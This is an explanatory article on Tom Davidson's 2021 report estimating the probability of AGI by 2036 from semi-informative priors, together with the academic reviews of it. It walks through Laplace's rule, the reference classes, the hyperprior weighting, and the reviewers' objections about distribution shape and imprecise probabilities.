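# Reviews of Tom Davidson's "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"

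## What did Davidson's report estimate, and who reviewed it?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds work on reducing the risks of advanced AI and wanted estimates of when such systems might arrive. On 25 March 2021 it published a forecast by Tom Davidson, then a researcher on its staff. According to Lawfare's profile *Tom Davidson*, he has a degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute after Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also published three outside reviews of Davidson's work, with his reply to each.

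Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A collection of narrow systems qualifies if together they can do these tasks. A program that matched a good lawyer at a thousand times the lawyer's fee would not count as AGI.

Tom Davidson's report forecasts AGI by taking the outside view, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for forecasting from how similar cases went, without studying the steps that remain in this one. Davidson sets aside the inside view, which most people start with and which considers how capable the best AI systems are, what they still lack and how fast the gap is closing. To fix what the forecaster may know, he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field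 of AI. This person knows the general record of science and technology, and knows that experts think AGI is possible in principle. Once a year they learn how many researchers worked on AI, how much computation those researchers used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. They never hear about particular AI systems, such as chess programs or language models. The report estimates what probability this person, in 2021, should give to AGI by some later year.

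Davidson focuses on the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had developed it by the end of 2020. He writes this as pr(AGI by 2036). The date comes from a 2016 blog post in which Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years above 10%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The calculation starts from an old puzzle. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability p of success, and spread his belief evenly over every value of p between 0 and 1. A belief of this kind, held before the evidence comes in, is a prior, and statisticians call an even spread like Laplace's an uninformative one. Updating it on the record gives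 the rule of succession:

probability that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The result is the same as if one had watched two extra trials before the real ones began, one a success and the other a failure. (Davidson's blog summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, once prints the denominator as "trials + 1". That is a slip, and the worked examples around it use the correct "+ 2".)

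For AGI, let each calendar year be a trial. The years 1957 to 2020 make 64 trials and no successes, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is the product of the yearly chances of failure, in which each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

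That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The problem with this rule is easier to see at the start of the field. In 1956 there had been no trials, so the rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), a 50% chance that the field would succeed in its first year. The chance of failing in all of the first ten years is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the chance of AGI by the end of 1966 is 91%. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects tend to take would have rejected that forecast at the time. Davidson argues that this early optimism also inflates the estimate for 2036, so correcting the starting value lowers it.

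Laplace's rule has a second defect here. Its answer depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the right length. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but adds some of the knowledge that Laplace's uniform prior leaves out. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. Four inputs determine it, and certain values of those inputs reproduce Laplace's calculation.

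Two of the inputs determine how many failures to count. The start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence of how difficult the task is, and Davidson mostly uses 1956. The trial definition specifies what counts as one attempt. A calendar year is the simplest choice, but Davidson also defines trials by fixed percentage increases in researcher-years or in computation.

The other two inputs describe belief before any trial. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule puts at 1/2. Davidson sets it much lower by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies and research goals. This approach also solves the slicing problem. If one fixes the chance of success in the first twenty years at, say, 10%, switching from yearly to monthly trials increases the number of trials and lowers the chance of success on each, and the two changes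 cancel.

The number of virtual successes, the last input, governs how fast failures lower the estimate. Its name comes from the imaginary trials in Laplace's rule. Suppose one begins with α virtual successes and β virtual failures, neither of which has to be a whole number. (In technical terms, belief about p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β.) Before any real trial, the chance of success is the share of virtual trials that succeeded, α/(α + β). After n real failures it is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α, and writing γ for (α + β)/α, which is one over the first-trial probability, gives the general formula:

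next-trial probability = 1 / (γ + n/α)

Laplace's rule is the case γ = 2 and α = 1. Writing the formula this way is useful because the denominator has a separate term for each reason for doubt. The term γ represents how hard AGI looked before anyone tried, and n/α represents the doubt added by the failures since.

For a given first-trial probability, a smaller α means that each failure lowers the estimated chance of success more. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty yearly trials fail. With α = 0.1, the yearly chance drops to 1/600, even though fifty failures are not very surprising when one success in a hundred tries is expected. With α = 10 it drops only to 1/105, and with α = 1 it drops to 1/150, which Davidson finds the most reasonable. He favours values between 0.5 and 1, more on intuition than argument, and uses 1 through most of the report.

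### The calendar-year case

Davidson's central first-trial probability for calendar years is 1/300, so γ = 300. With α = 1 and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. The chance that every year from 2021 to 2036 fails is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

and so pr(AGI by 2036) = 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2%. (The explainer by the research institute Epoch AI, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself. The true input is 1/300, about 0.3%.)

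The 64 failures lower the estimate only slightly here, because 1/300 with α = 1 already implies an even chance that AGI takes three centuries or more. By the same arithmetic, someone using these inputs in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI in the first sixteen years of research at 1 − 299/315, or about 5.1%. In 2021, the figure for the next sixteen years is 4.2%. Under Laplace's rule, the corresponding fall is from 94% to 20%.

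Other choices of the first-trial probability, all with a 1956 start, give the following.

| First-trial probability | Chance for 2021 (α = 1) | pr(AGI by 2036), α = 1 | pr(AGI by 2036), α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's value) | 1/66 | 20% | 11% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% | 8.0% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which is also the input that Davidson found hardest to determine. Changing it moves the estimate far more than changing the start-time does, at least in the lower half of the table. At the central setting, moving the start-time from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

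Davidson concludes from this that the long record of failure to build AGI cannot by itself justify a probability below about 5% that AGI will be developed by 2036, though people often cite that record to argue that AGI must be far off. Within his framework, the failures do rule out great confidence that AGI is close. But to reach 1%, one needs to have believed in 1956, before any failure, that building AGI would probably take many centuries.

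### The published estimates and their declared limits

The 4% calendar-year figure is one of three that go into Davidson's overall estimate. Because the number of AI researchers and the computation they use have both grown fast, the other two trial definitions put more trials in the years before 2036. Their central estimates are therefore higher, at 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computation. Davidson combines the three using a hyperprior, a set of weights over different versions of the calculation, and reserves an initial 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The published probability of AGI is about 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

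Davidson puts these central figures within ranges of 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. Unlike a survey's margin of error, these ranges have no stated confidence level. He calculated each end by shifting several inputs in the same direction at once. The low end uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, gives no weight to computation and assigns an initial 20% probability to AGI being impossible. The high end uses 1/100 and puts most of its weight on a late start-time, so that few failures count against AGI. Davidson regards both ends as fairly extreme.

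He was also frank that the numbers are degrees of belief and that another person using the same framework would reach different ones. He calls all his arguments for the first-trial probability "fairly weak", and does not think any of the results deserve more than one significant figure. (The report's own tables bear him out: the central estimate for 2036 appears as 7.5% in one place and 8.0% in another.)

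The report's largest limitation, built into its question, is that it leaves out what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving, what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, and when AI researchers expect AGI to arrive. Davidson concedes that for some readers this is the most important evidence. One way of setting the computation trials does use estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, which he admits departs somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. The resulting estimate is a starting point, which readers should raise or lower based on the evidence it leaves out.

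In 2021 Davidson thought the most obvious correction to the framework was to lower its near-term probabilities, because the AI systems of the day fell well short of AGI. Assuming that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2025 lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, because it removes five years in which AGI could have been developed and adds five years to the record of failure.

He listed other weaknesses too. The framework gives every trial the same unknown chance of success, which is unrealistic for a research field where later work builds on earlier results. It also cannot make good use of an end-point, which is a date or an amount of computation by which someone feels sure that AGI will exist. The judgements behind the inputs are too coarse to reflect a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI.

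### The reviewers

Four people wrote the three reviews. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser wrote one together, the economist Robin Hanson wrote another, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern wrote the third. Davidson refers to "three academics" in the text, but in his acknowledgements he thanks all four for reviewing the full report.

The reviewers worked from a draft. Halpern wrote his review as answers to a questionnaire. He was first asked to summarize the report's main claims, then to say whether its central question makes sense, what the report contributes, which considerations it misses and what needs fixing before publication. In a second part, he was invited to disagree with any of four specific choices Davidson had made, such as the type of probability distribution. Halpern found the central question completely clear and objected only to how Davidson answered it.

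One question in the questionnaire is whether the reviewer would have preferred a different estimate from the draft's, which gave a probability of around 7% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 17%. The published report gives 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. The questionnaire's table of results for calendar years, researcher-years and computation matches the published one, so an objection to those components applies equally to both versions.

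Davidson used some of the reviewers' suggestions in the final text. He credits Hájek and Strasser with a way of choosing the number of virtual successes. If AGI clearly belongs with one group of past projects, and those projects were all about equally hard, one can be confident of AGI's difficulty and should use more virtual successes. He also lists comparison groups that reviewers proposed but he did not adopt, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. He answered larger disagreements in writing, and Open Philanthropy published each review with his reply appended. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), dated 9 December, opens by remarking that good mathematical papers state their assumptions in the abstract and introduction, while readers of other papers have to dig for them.

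## Can past technologies and repeated trials stand in for AI research?

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability, the most important input, from four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that he treats as similar enough to AGI to inform its probability. Some classes give high probabilities and others low ones, so the result depends less on any single comparison.

### The four reference classes

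| Reference class | First-trial probability | pr(AGI by 2036) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious research field | at least 1/1000 | at least 1% | most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | some |
| Other exciting technologies now in development | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/180 | 6% | least |

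The case for the research-field class is that science has often reached very ambitious goals within decades. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, and by 1969 people had landed on the moon. Davidson concludes from cases like these that a goal of this kind should be given a 5% to 50% chance of success in its first fifty years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability between about 1/1000 and 1/50.

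A list of successes cannot yield a success rate because it leaves out the projects that failed, a selection bias Davidson admits. He also told a reader that even in a list of the best examples of fast progress, the average milestone took more than fifty years. So the 5% is a judgement that the examples make plausible, and the lower bound of the overall estimate depends on it.

Davidson uses the class of transformative technologies to set a ceiling on the yearly chance of AGI. AGI would be one such technology, so its yearly chance cannot exceed the chance that some transformative technology arrives that year. He counts two in history, the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is one in 5,000 a year, which would put pr(AGI by 2036) at only 0.3%. He gets a far higher ceiling by assuming that a transformation is more likely in years with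 more technological progress, since progress is much faster now than in antiquity. His estimates of the yearly chance in 1957 then range from 1/40 to 1/130, and he settles on a ceiling of 1/100. These estimates depend heavily on the count of two, because counting three transformations gives 1/27 to 1/87, all above his ceiling.

Comparing AGI with other exciting technologies tests whether a forecast is consistent. If a forecaster gives AGI a decent probability just because it is the goal of a research field, they must do the same for every other ambitious goal of this kind, and may end up predicting many more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. Davidson found that first-trial probabilities above 1/100 might lead to this absurd result, but he had no good argument that lower ones would.

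For mathematical conjectures he used an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, of how long mathematicians took to resolve them. It gives 6% by 2036. (The 1/180 in the table is the first-trial probability that reproduces this figure.)

Taking all four together, Davidson favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and says he would pick about 1/300 if he had to choose one number. He doesn't derive that number from a formula, though it is close to the geometric mean of the range's endpoints. Using 1/300 gives the 4% calendar-year estimate.

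The forecaster is supposed to choose the starting value as if it were 1956, but Davidson chose it in 2020. He has conceded in discussion that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his range. If it did, he counted the same failures twice, once in the starting value and once in the update, and his estimate is too low. He also accepted that the optimism of AI's founders before the Dartmouth workshop is some reason for a higher starting value, though not one as high as Laplace's 1/2.

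### Other comparisons

Reviewers proposed several further classes, including one of ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheap gold, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying and flying to the moon. Only the moon flight has happened, so this class would lower the estimate. It is doubtful that AGI belongs in it, because for most of history there was no research field devoted to these ambitions, or good reason to think them feasible.

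Another suggestion was to measure the time between the conception of a technology and its realisation, such as the century or so between Charles Babbage's designs for a computing machine and Alan Turing. In Davidson's framework, with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a median wait of about a hundred years, so this comparison would favour the top of his range. However, like his own list of successes, this method leaves out technologies that were never realised.

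Halpern thought mathematics deserved more attention. Davidson had discounted the conjectures because solving one is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. Halpern agreed, but took their record as evidence about how likely a breakthrough is, which may matter a lot for AGI. He added that the answer depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough, which was part of why he had low confidence in all the numbers. He also wanted the report to discuss economists' work on the likelihood of breakthroughs, some of which uses other families of priors. Giving the conjectures more weight would have little practical effect, moving the calendar-year figure from 4% towards 6%.

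### Researchers and computation as trials

The reference classes treat AI as a research field of ordinary size and growth. Davidson then corrects for its unusually fast growth. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4% a year between 1930 and 2014, and he takes this as typical. His sources' estimates for AI ranged from 3% to 21%. He prefers 11%, the average yearly growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the previous twenty years.

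If a 4% increase in researchers counts as one trial, a field growing at 11% gets through 11/4 = 2.75 trials a year. (The blog summary misprints this as 3.75.) Each trial keeps the first-trial probability of 1/300. Applying the same rate since 1956, there were 176 failures by the end of 2020, and 44 more trials will take place by the end of 2036. The chance that all 44 fail is

(299 + 176) / (299 + 176 + 44) = 475/519 ≈ 0.915

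which leaves about 8.5% for AGI. With the more exact typical growth rate of 4.3%, the result is 8.1%, in line with Davidson's published 8%. Nearly three times as many trials only doubles the probability, because the faster rate also adds failures to the record. The misprinted 3.75 would have given 10%, so the slip did not enter the results.

Davidson counts percentage increases in total research effort as trials because research has diminishing returns and nobody knows the scale of effort that AGI requires. If he had counted every researcher-year as a trial, nearly all the probability would have fallen within a range where total effort grows 10- to 100-fold. A field growing exponentially would cover that range in about twenty years.

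Halpern found it strange to describe the number of AI researchers as growing at a constant exponential rate, since there would eventually be more researchers than people. Davidson replied only that he had edited the passage for clarity. The objection has little force for 2036, because sixteen years of 11% growth would make the field about five times larger, but it matters more for 2100. In his published curves, Davidson assumes that growth falls to 4.3% after 2036, which still makes the field almost eighty times larger in 2100 than in 2020. He calls these later assumptions crude.

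Computation gives the highest central estimate, 15%. Davidson has two ways of deciding how much extra computation counts as a trial. One starts from OpenAI's finding that reaching a given performance on an image classification task took 44 times less computation than it had seven years earlier. If cumulative research effort doubled over those years, a 1% increase in researchers was equivalent to about a 5% increase in computation. A trial is then a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems. To forecast how many such increases will happen by 2036, he assumes that spending rises to $1 billion and the cost of computation falls a hundredfold.

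The other way is to assume a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers have used as much computation on one system as a human brain performs in its first thirty years or, in a second version, as much as the whole evolution of the brain took. Davidson thinks a lifetime's computation is probably too little and evolution's probably too much. He initially gives computation 30% of the weight in his overall estimate, with 25 of those 30 percentage points going to the brain comparisons. The evolution version, with 15 points, also has a late start-time, so few past failures count against it. The figure for computation therefore depends more on assumptions about brains than on the record of past technologies.

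### Is research a series of trials?

All these versions still assume that every trial has the same chance of success, which Davidson concedes is unrealistic. A commenter on Epoch AI's explainer denied that there is a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless.

Halpern objected that the chance of success changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, he argued, the forecaster has to recalculate the parameters after each one because the task has changed. Politics could also change the chance of success. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed to have made a major breakthrough, to stop it from getting AGI first. He added that such scenarios are easy to invent and that nobody can be sure of having covered them all.

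Defining trials by researchers or computation partly accounts for this, because a ban that slowed the growth of either would mean fewer trials a year and so a lower probability of AGI. But the forecaster still has to predict the ban, and the record of failures since 1956 doesn't help with that.

Davidson answers the more basic complaint in an appendix by showing that he can do without trials altogether. One can simply state how likely AGI is to arrive in each year, as seen from 1956. With one virtual success, the probability that it arrives in year n is approximately

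P(n) ≈ β / (β + n)²

where β is the number of virtual failures, 299 in the central case. β is also the median wait in years. The curve is highest in the first year and has fallen to a quarter of its starting height by year 299. Anyone who finds this curve a reasonable statement of belief can accept the results without believing that research consists of repeated draws from an urn.

### Hanson's objection about low percentiles

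Hanson worried about the shape of that curve, which falls from the very start and so makes early success relatively likely. If the true distribution instead starts low and peaks around the middle, the two can have the same median and still differ greatly at the early end. Hanson was therefore more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate medians than low percentiles, and noted that Davidson's analysis mainly produces low percentiles.

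An example, with numbers that are not Hanson's, shows how large the error can be. It compares two distributions for the wait until some event, both with a median of 60 years. One is exponential, so the chance per year never changes. The other is normal, with a standard deviation of 20 years.

| Event happens within | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 17% | 1.4% |
| 40 years | 37% | 16% |
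| 60 years | 50% | 50% |

At 16 years the exponential figure is twelve times the normal one. Davidson's own case shows a similar gap. His curve, with a median of 299 years from 1956, gives a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 100 years gives about 0.5%.

There is a good reply to this, however. The normal distribution in that example gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the first fifty years of research, and Davidson's most important reference class calls for at least 5%. He set the early probabilities by comparison with other research fields, and the median of three centuries followed from them, not the other way around. Hanson's warning would be decisive against someone who knew only the median. Against Davidson, the question is again whether 5% in fifty years is a sound minimum, and the evidence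 for that is the list of successes.

Davidson also rejects normal distributions because they imply that, after 500 years of failure, each further year of failure should make a forecaster more confident of success in the next. This objection doesn't rule out every distribution with a peak. He allows that a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail, could be reasonable for someone who can name a level of effort by which AGI will probably exist.

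### Do the inputs matter more than the shape?

Davidson's general defence is that the result depends on his inputs rather than on the mathematical form. These inputs are the view of how hard AGI looked at the outset, the rule for learning from failure, and the forecasts of researcher numbers and computation. If those stay fixed, he argues, any other reasonable distribution would change pr(AGI by 2036) by less than a factor of two. Davidson gave this test when Halpern asked what made a family of distributions "adequate". The test is loose, since a factor of two either side of 8% covers everything from 4% to 16%.

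One of his checks compares his own curve with two flatter ones. In the geometric distribution, the forecaster never learns from failure, so the chance of success in the next year never changes. In the constant version, a forecaster in 1956 would consider AGI equally likely to arrive in any given year.

| First-trial probability | Davidson's curve | Geometric | Constant, as printed | Constant, corrected |
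|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% | 44% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/500 | 2.8% | 3.15% | 3.20% | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.59% | 1.60% | 1.7% |

The correction is needed because the printed figures for the constant version are just sixteen times the first-trial probability. Davidson describes them as conditional on no AGI by 2020, so they should be divided by the chance of reaching 2020 without it. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, that chance is only 36%, and 16% becomes 44%. Davidson would not endorse the 44% as a forecast, because he thinks a constant distribution makes sense only for someone who knows a date by which AGI will exist. But his table was meant to support his claim that a flatter curve makes little difference. The claim holds at his central value of 1/300 and below, but at 1/100, the top of his preferred range, the shape of the curve changes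 the answer by a factor of five.

Davidson's other check bears directly on Halpern's example. He built conjunctive models, in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own semi-informative prior, and sequential models, in which those achievements must come one after another. Both make AGI much less likely in the early decades, which is reasonable because nobody could have built it by 1959. Davidson then chose inputs that gave his sequential model and the original framework the same chance of AGI within a hundred years. After about fifty years, the sequential model gave a higher chance of success on the next trial than the original framework did, but less than twice as high.

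As Davidson states, the agreement depends on his sequential models having no information about how many steps remained in 2020, which could have been as few as one. Once enough time has passed for every step to have been completed, such a model behaves much like the simple framework.

The factor of two depends on the agnosticism. Suppose researchers have worked on three independent steps in parallel since 1956, all three are known to be unfinished, and each has Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2. Each step then has a 20% chance of completion by 2036, so the chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. With two steps left, the chance is 4%, and with one it is the original 20%.

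Davidson calls his argument inconclusive because he analysed only a few types of sequential model, and he says that models built in other ways might differ more. His agnosticism about the number of remaining steps is legitimate for the question he set, because a forecaster isolated since 1956 would have no idea how many are left. People who have followed the field may have some idea, and for them that number can matter far more than the choice between 1/300 and 1/100.

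## Should the answer be a single probability?

Davidson was unsure which inputs were right, so his published 8% is a weighted average over several update rules, each a full choice of the four inputs. Hájek, Strasser and Halpern all questioned whether such an exercise should produce a single number.

### Averaging over update rules

The weights come from the hyperprior. Each rule starts with a weight that reflects how plausible it would have seemed in 1956, and the weight then rises or falls according to how well the rule predicted the absence of AGI. Davidson explains the procedure with a red button. God has flipped a coin. If it landed heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a sound is

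0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 1% = 40.5%

You press the button and hear nothing. Silence had a 20% chance if the coin landed heads and a 99% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads falls from 50% to about 17%. The chance of a sound on the next press is then 0.17 × 80% + 0.83 × 1%, or about 14%. Likewise, because AGI did not arrive by 2020, an update rule that gave it an 80% chance of arriving by then should lose most of its weight to one that gave it a 1% chance.

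Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind because fixed weights lead to inconsistent bets. Suppose each press of the button has a 50% chance of making a sound on one hypothesis and no chance on the other, and Alex gives each hypothesis a weight of 50%, whatever happens. Alex must then think it at least 50% likely that the button will never make a sound, so he can give at most a 50% chance to hearing one in three presses. But he also puts the chance of a sound at 25% before each press, which makes the chance of at least one sound in three presses 1 − 0.75³, or 58%.

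A bookmaker could exploit this, as the following example shows (the stakes are not Davidson's). Averaging the two hypotheses, Alex puts the chance of a sound within three presses at 28/64, so he will sell the bookmaker a ticket for $28 that pays $64 if there is one. Before each press, until there is a sound, the bookmaker then sells Alex a ticket on that press, priced at Alex's probability of 25%. The three tickets pay $36, $48 and $64, and cost $9, $12 and $16. Alex loses $9 whichever press makes the sound, or if none does.

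AGI forecasts that average the rules using fixed weights have the same fault. The probability of AGI by the end of 2022 depends on whether one averages the rules' two-year forecasts, or averages their forecasts for 2021 and then their forecasts for 2022.

The effect of the updating depends on how far apart the rules are. Davidson tried several combinations of calendar-year rules, with equal initial weights within each combination.

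| First-trial probabilities | Weights in 2020 | pr(AGI by 2036), updated weights | pr(AGI by 2036), fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 39% and 61% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17% and 83% | 10% | 13% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 7%, 36% and 56% | 5.4% | 9.5% |

Within Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, updating changes the result by less than one percentage point. It mostly removes the influence of rules that were very optimistic in 1956.

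Each year without AGI raises the weight on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. If that hypothesis starts with a weight of 20% and the other rule has a first-trial probability of 1/300, its weight grows to 23% by 2020, and including it lowers pr(AGI by 2036) from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, its weight grows to 67% and the estimate falls from 18% to 5.9%. This is lower than the 7.9% that results from a first-trial probability of 1/50, so a forecaster who was more optimistic in 1956 can end up more pessimistic in 2021. Davidson finds such large shifts towards impossibility implausible, and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

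Rules with a late start-time lose almost no weight. When Davidson paired the central calendar-year rule with an aggressive computation rule that starts in 1956, the computation rule's weight fell from 50% to 23%. When he instead used the version of the computation rule based on the brain's evolution, its weight rose to 55%. The hyperprior therefore does little to reduce the weight of the rule that contributes some of the highest probabilities to the final average.

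### Sharp and imprecise probabilities

Hájek and Strasser read a draft with a central estimate of 7.3%. They thought this was a nice summary of Davidson's conclusion but objected to its precision, especially the decimal place, because the question and many of the inputs are vague and Davidson had to make subjective choices. The published headline estimate is 8%, though 7.3% still appears in a footnote.

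Rounding also has drawbacks. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues coarsened 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal expressions of probability, including ones recommended to intelligence analysts, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. This is a good reason to write "8%" instead of "unlikely". It is weaker support for adding a decimal place, and nobody has a comparable record of scored forecasts about AGI.

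Hájek and Strasser made two separate proposals. The modest one is to accept a wider range of probabilities as reasonable on the same evidence, so one person could settle on 3% and another on 15% without either making a mistake. Each would still have a single number to bet with. Davidson can accept most of this, since he expects other people using his framework to reach different figures.

The reviewers raise the more radical proposal that one might insist, following the philosopher James Joyce, that no single number is permissible because the evidence doesn't support one. Joyce calls imprecise degrees of belief "the proper response to unspecific evidence", in a passage that Elga quotes in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a belief to a committee whose members each hold a different sharp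 probability. Someone's belief about AGI by 2036 might be the whole range from 1% to 18%, with no fact about where in the range they stand.

Hájek had earlier defended imprecise probabilities using the Pasadena game, a gamble with no well-defined expected value. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to playing it can no longer calculate the expected value of their options, but a probability of exactly zero is closed-minded. In *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, Hájek and Smithson (2012) recommend a range from zero to some positive number. Including zero makes decisions possible without ruling out the game entirely, which no single probability can do. Forecasting AGI doesn't raise this problem with infinite sums, so the case for imprecision there has to rest on how limited the evidence is.

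### Elga's bets

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, had argued against the radical view ten years before the reviews. He claimed that nobody can explain how a person with imprecise probabilities should act. Suppose someone tells you in advance that they will offer you two bets on tomorrow's weather, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses you $10 if it rains and wins you $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5, so it would be foolish to reject both. Nobody with a sharp probability of rain would reject both, because A is attractive if that probability is below 60% and B is attractive if it is above 40%.

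Now suppose your probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Each bet is favourable at some probabilities in that range and unfavourable at others, so both seem optional, and you may turn down A and then turn down B. The same can happen to someone whose probability of AGI by 2036 is the range from 1% to 18%. Suppose bet A loses $90 if AGI arrives by then and wins $10 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $95 if AGI arrives and loses $5 if it doesn't. Each bet is again optional, so this person may turn down both, even though together they guarantee $5.

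Requiring people to bet according to the midpoint of their range could avoid this problem. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to someone whose range is 10% to 80%. Elga objects that this brings back the exactness that imprecision was supposed to avoid.

Planning is a better answer. Someone who knows both bets are coming can decide at the outset to accept B if they reject A, and then stick to that plan. Elga replies that when B arrives, its payoffs are the same as if A had never been offered, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of "resolute choice", such as the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, think it can be rational to follow a plan even when it no longer serves one's current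 desires, because people who keep their plans do better at satisfying their desires. The planner never rejects both bets, which is all that is needed in Elga's example. Planning also seems a natural answer for a grant-maker, which can set a policy before it sees individual proposals.

Elga's argument doesn't count against the modest proposal. He notes that even if everyone must have a sharp probability, several different ones could be reasonable on the same evidence.

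### Halpern's objection

Halpern thought the draft's 7% was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he objected to seeking a single estimate at all. He compared a coin known to be fair with one whose bias is completely unknown. By symmetry, we assign heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, although we are far more confident in that figure for the fair one.

People often act on this kind of difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem from Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities can justify both choices by their expected winnings, because red would have to be both more and less likely than blue.

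A hyperprior keeps some of the difference between Halpern's coins. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at 1/2 for the fair coin but rises to 2/3 for the unknown coin under Laplace's rule. But someone who has to bet before the first toss uses only the average, which is 1/2 for both. Halpern complained that Davidson, by merging his update rules into one probability, lost the information about how little confidence anyone should have in it. He asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on his ranges, and said that he himself would not bet money on the conclusions.

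Halpern also worried about unknown unknowns. He couldn't name an obvious omission, but he was willing to bet that there were some, and guessed that ten smart people thinking together would come up with more factors. Davidson agreed that the report probably omits some factors, and that its results are only one perspective on when AGI will arrive. Halpern wanted forecasters to make clear how they deal with unknown unknowns, but did not suggest a method. Using a set of probabilities is not enough, because every member of the set may omit a factor that nobody has thought of.

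He did not find the probability of AGI by 2036 very interesting in itself, and his main criticism was that Davidson did not go on to discuss decisions. People want the probability in order to decide what to do, and the right way to express uncertainty may depend on how they decide.

### The weighted regret rule

The standard way to decide is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each of an act's possible outcomes by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. Halpern instead recommended minimax weighted expected regret, a rule he had developed with Samantha Leung. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2015.

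Halpern (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, represents uncertainty by a set of probability measures (complete assignments of probabilities), each with a weight. The weights are included because people who update each measure in an unweighted set separately do not always learn as they should. Davidson's rules with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 illustrate the problem. After 64 failures, the unweighted set still runs from 1.5% to 18%, and the 18% counts as much as the rest, even though the rule that produced it gave only a 12% chance of reaching 2020 without AGI. Weighting the set reduces that rule's influence.

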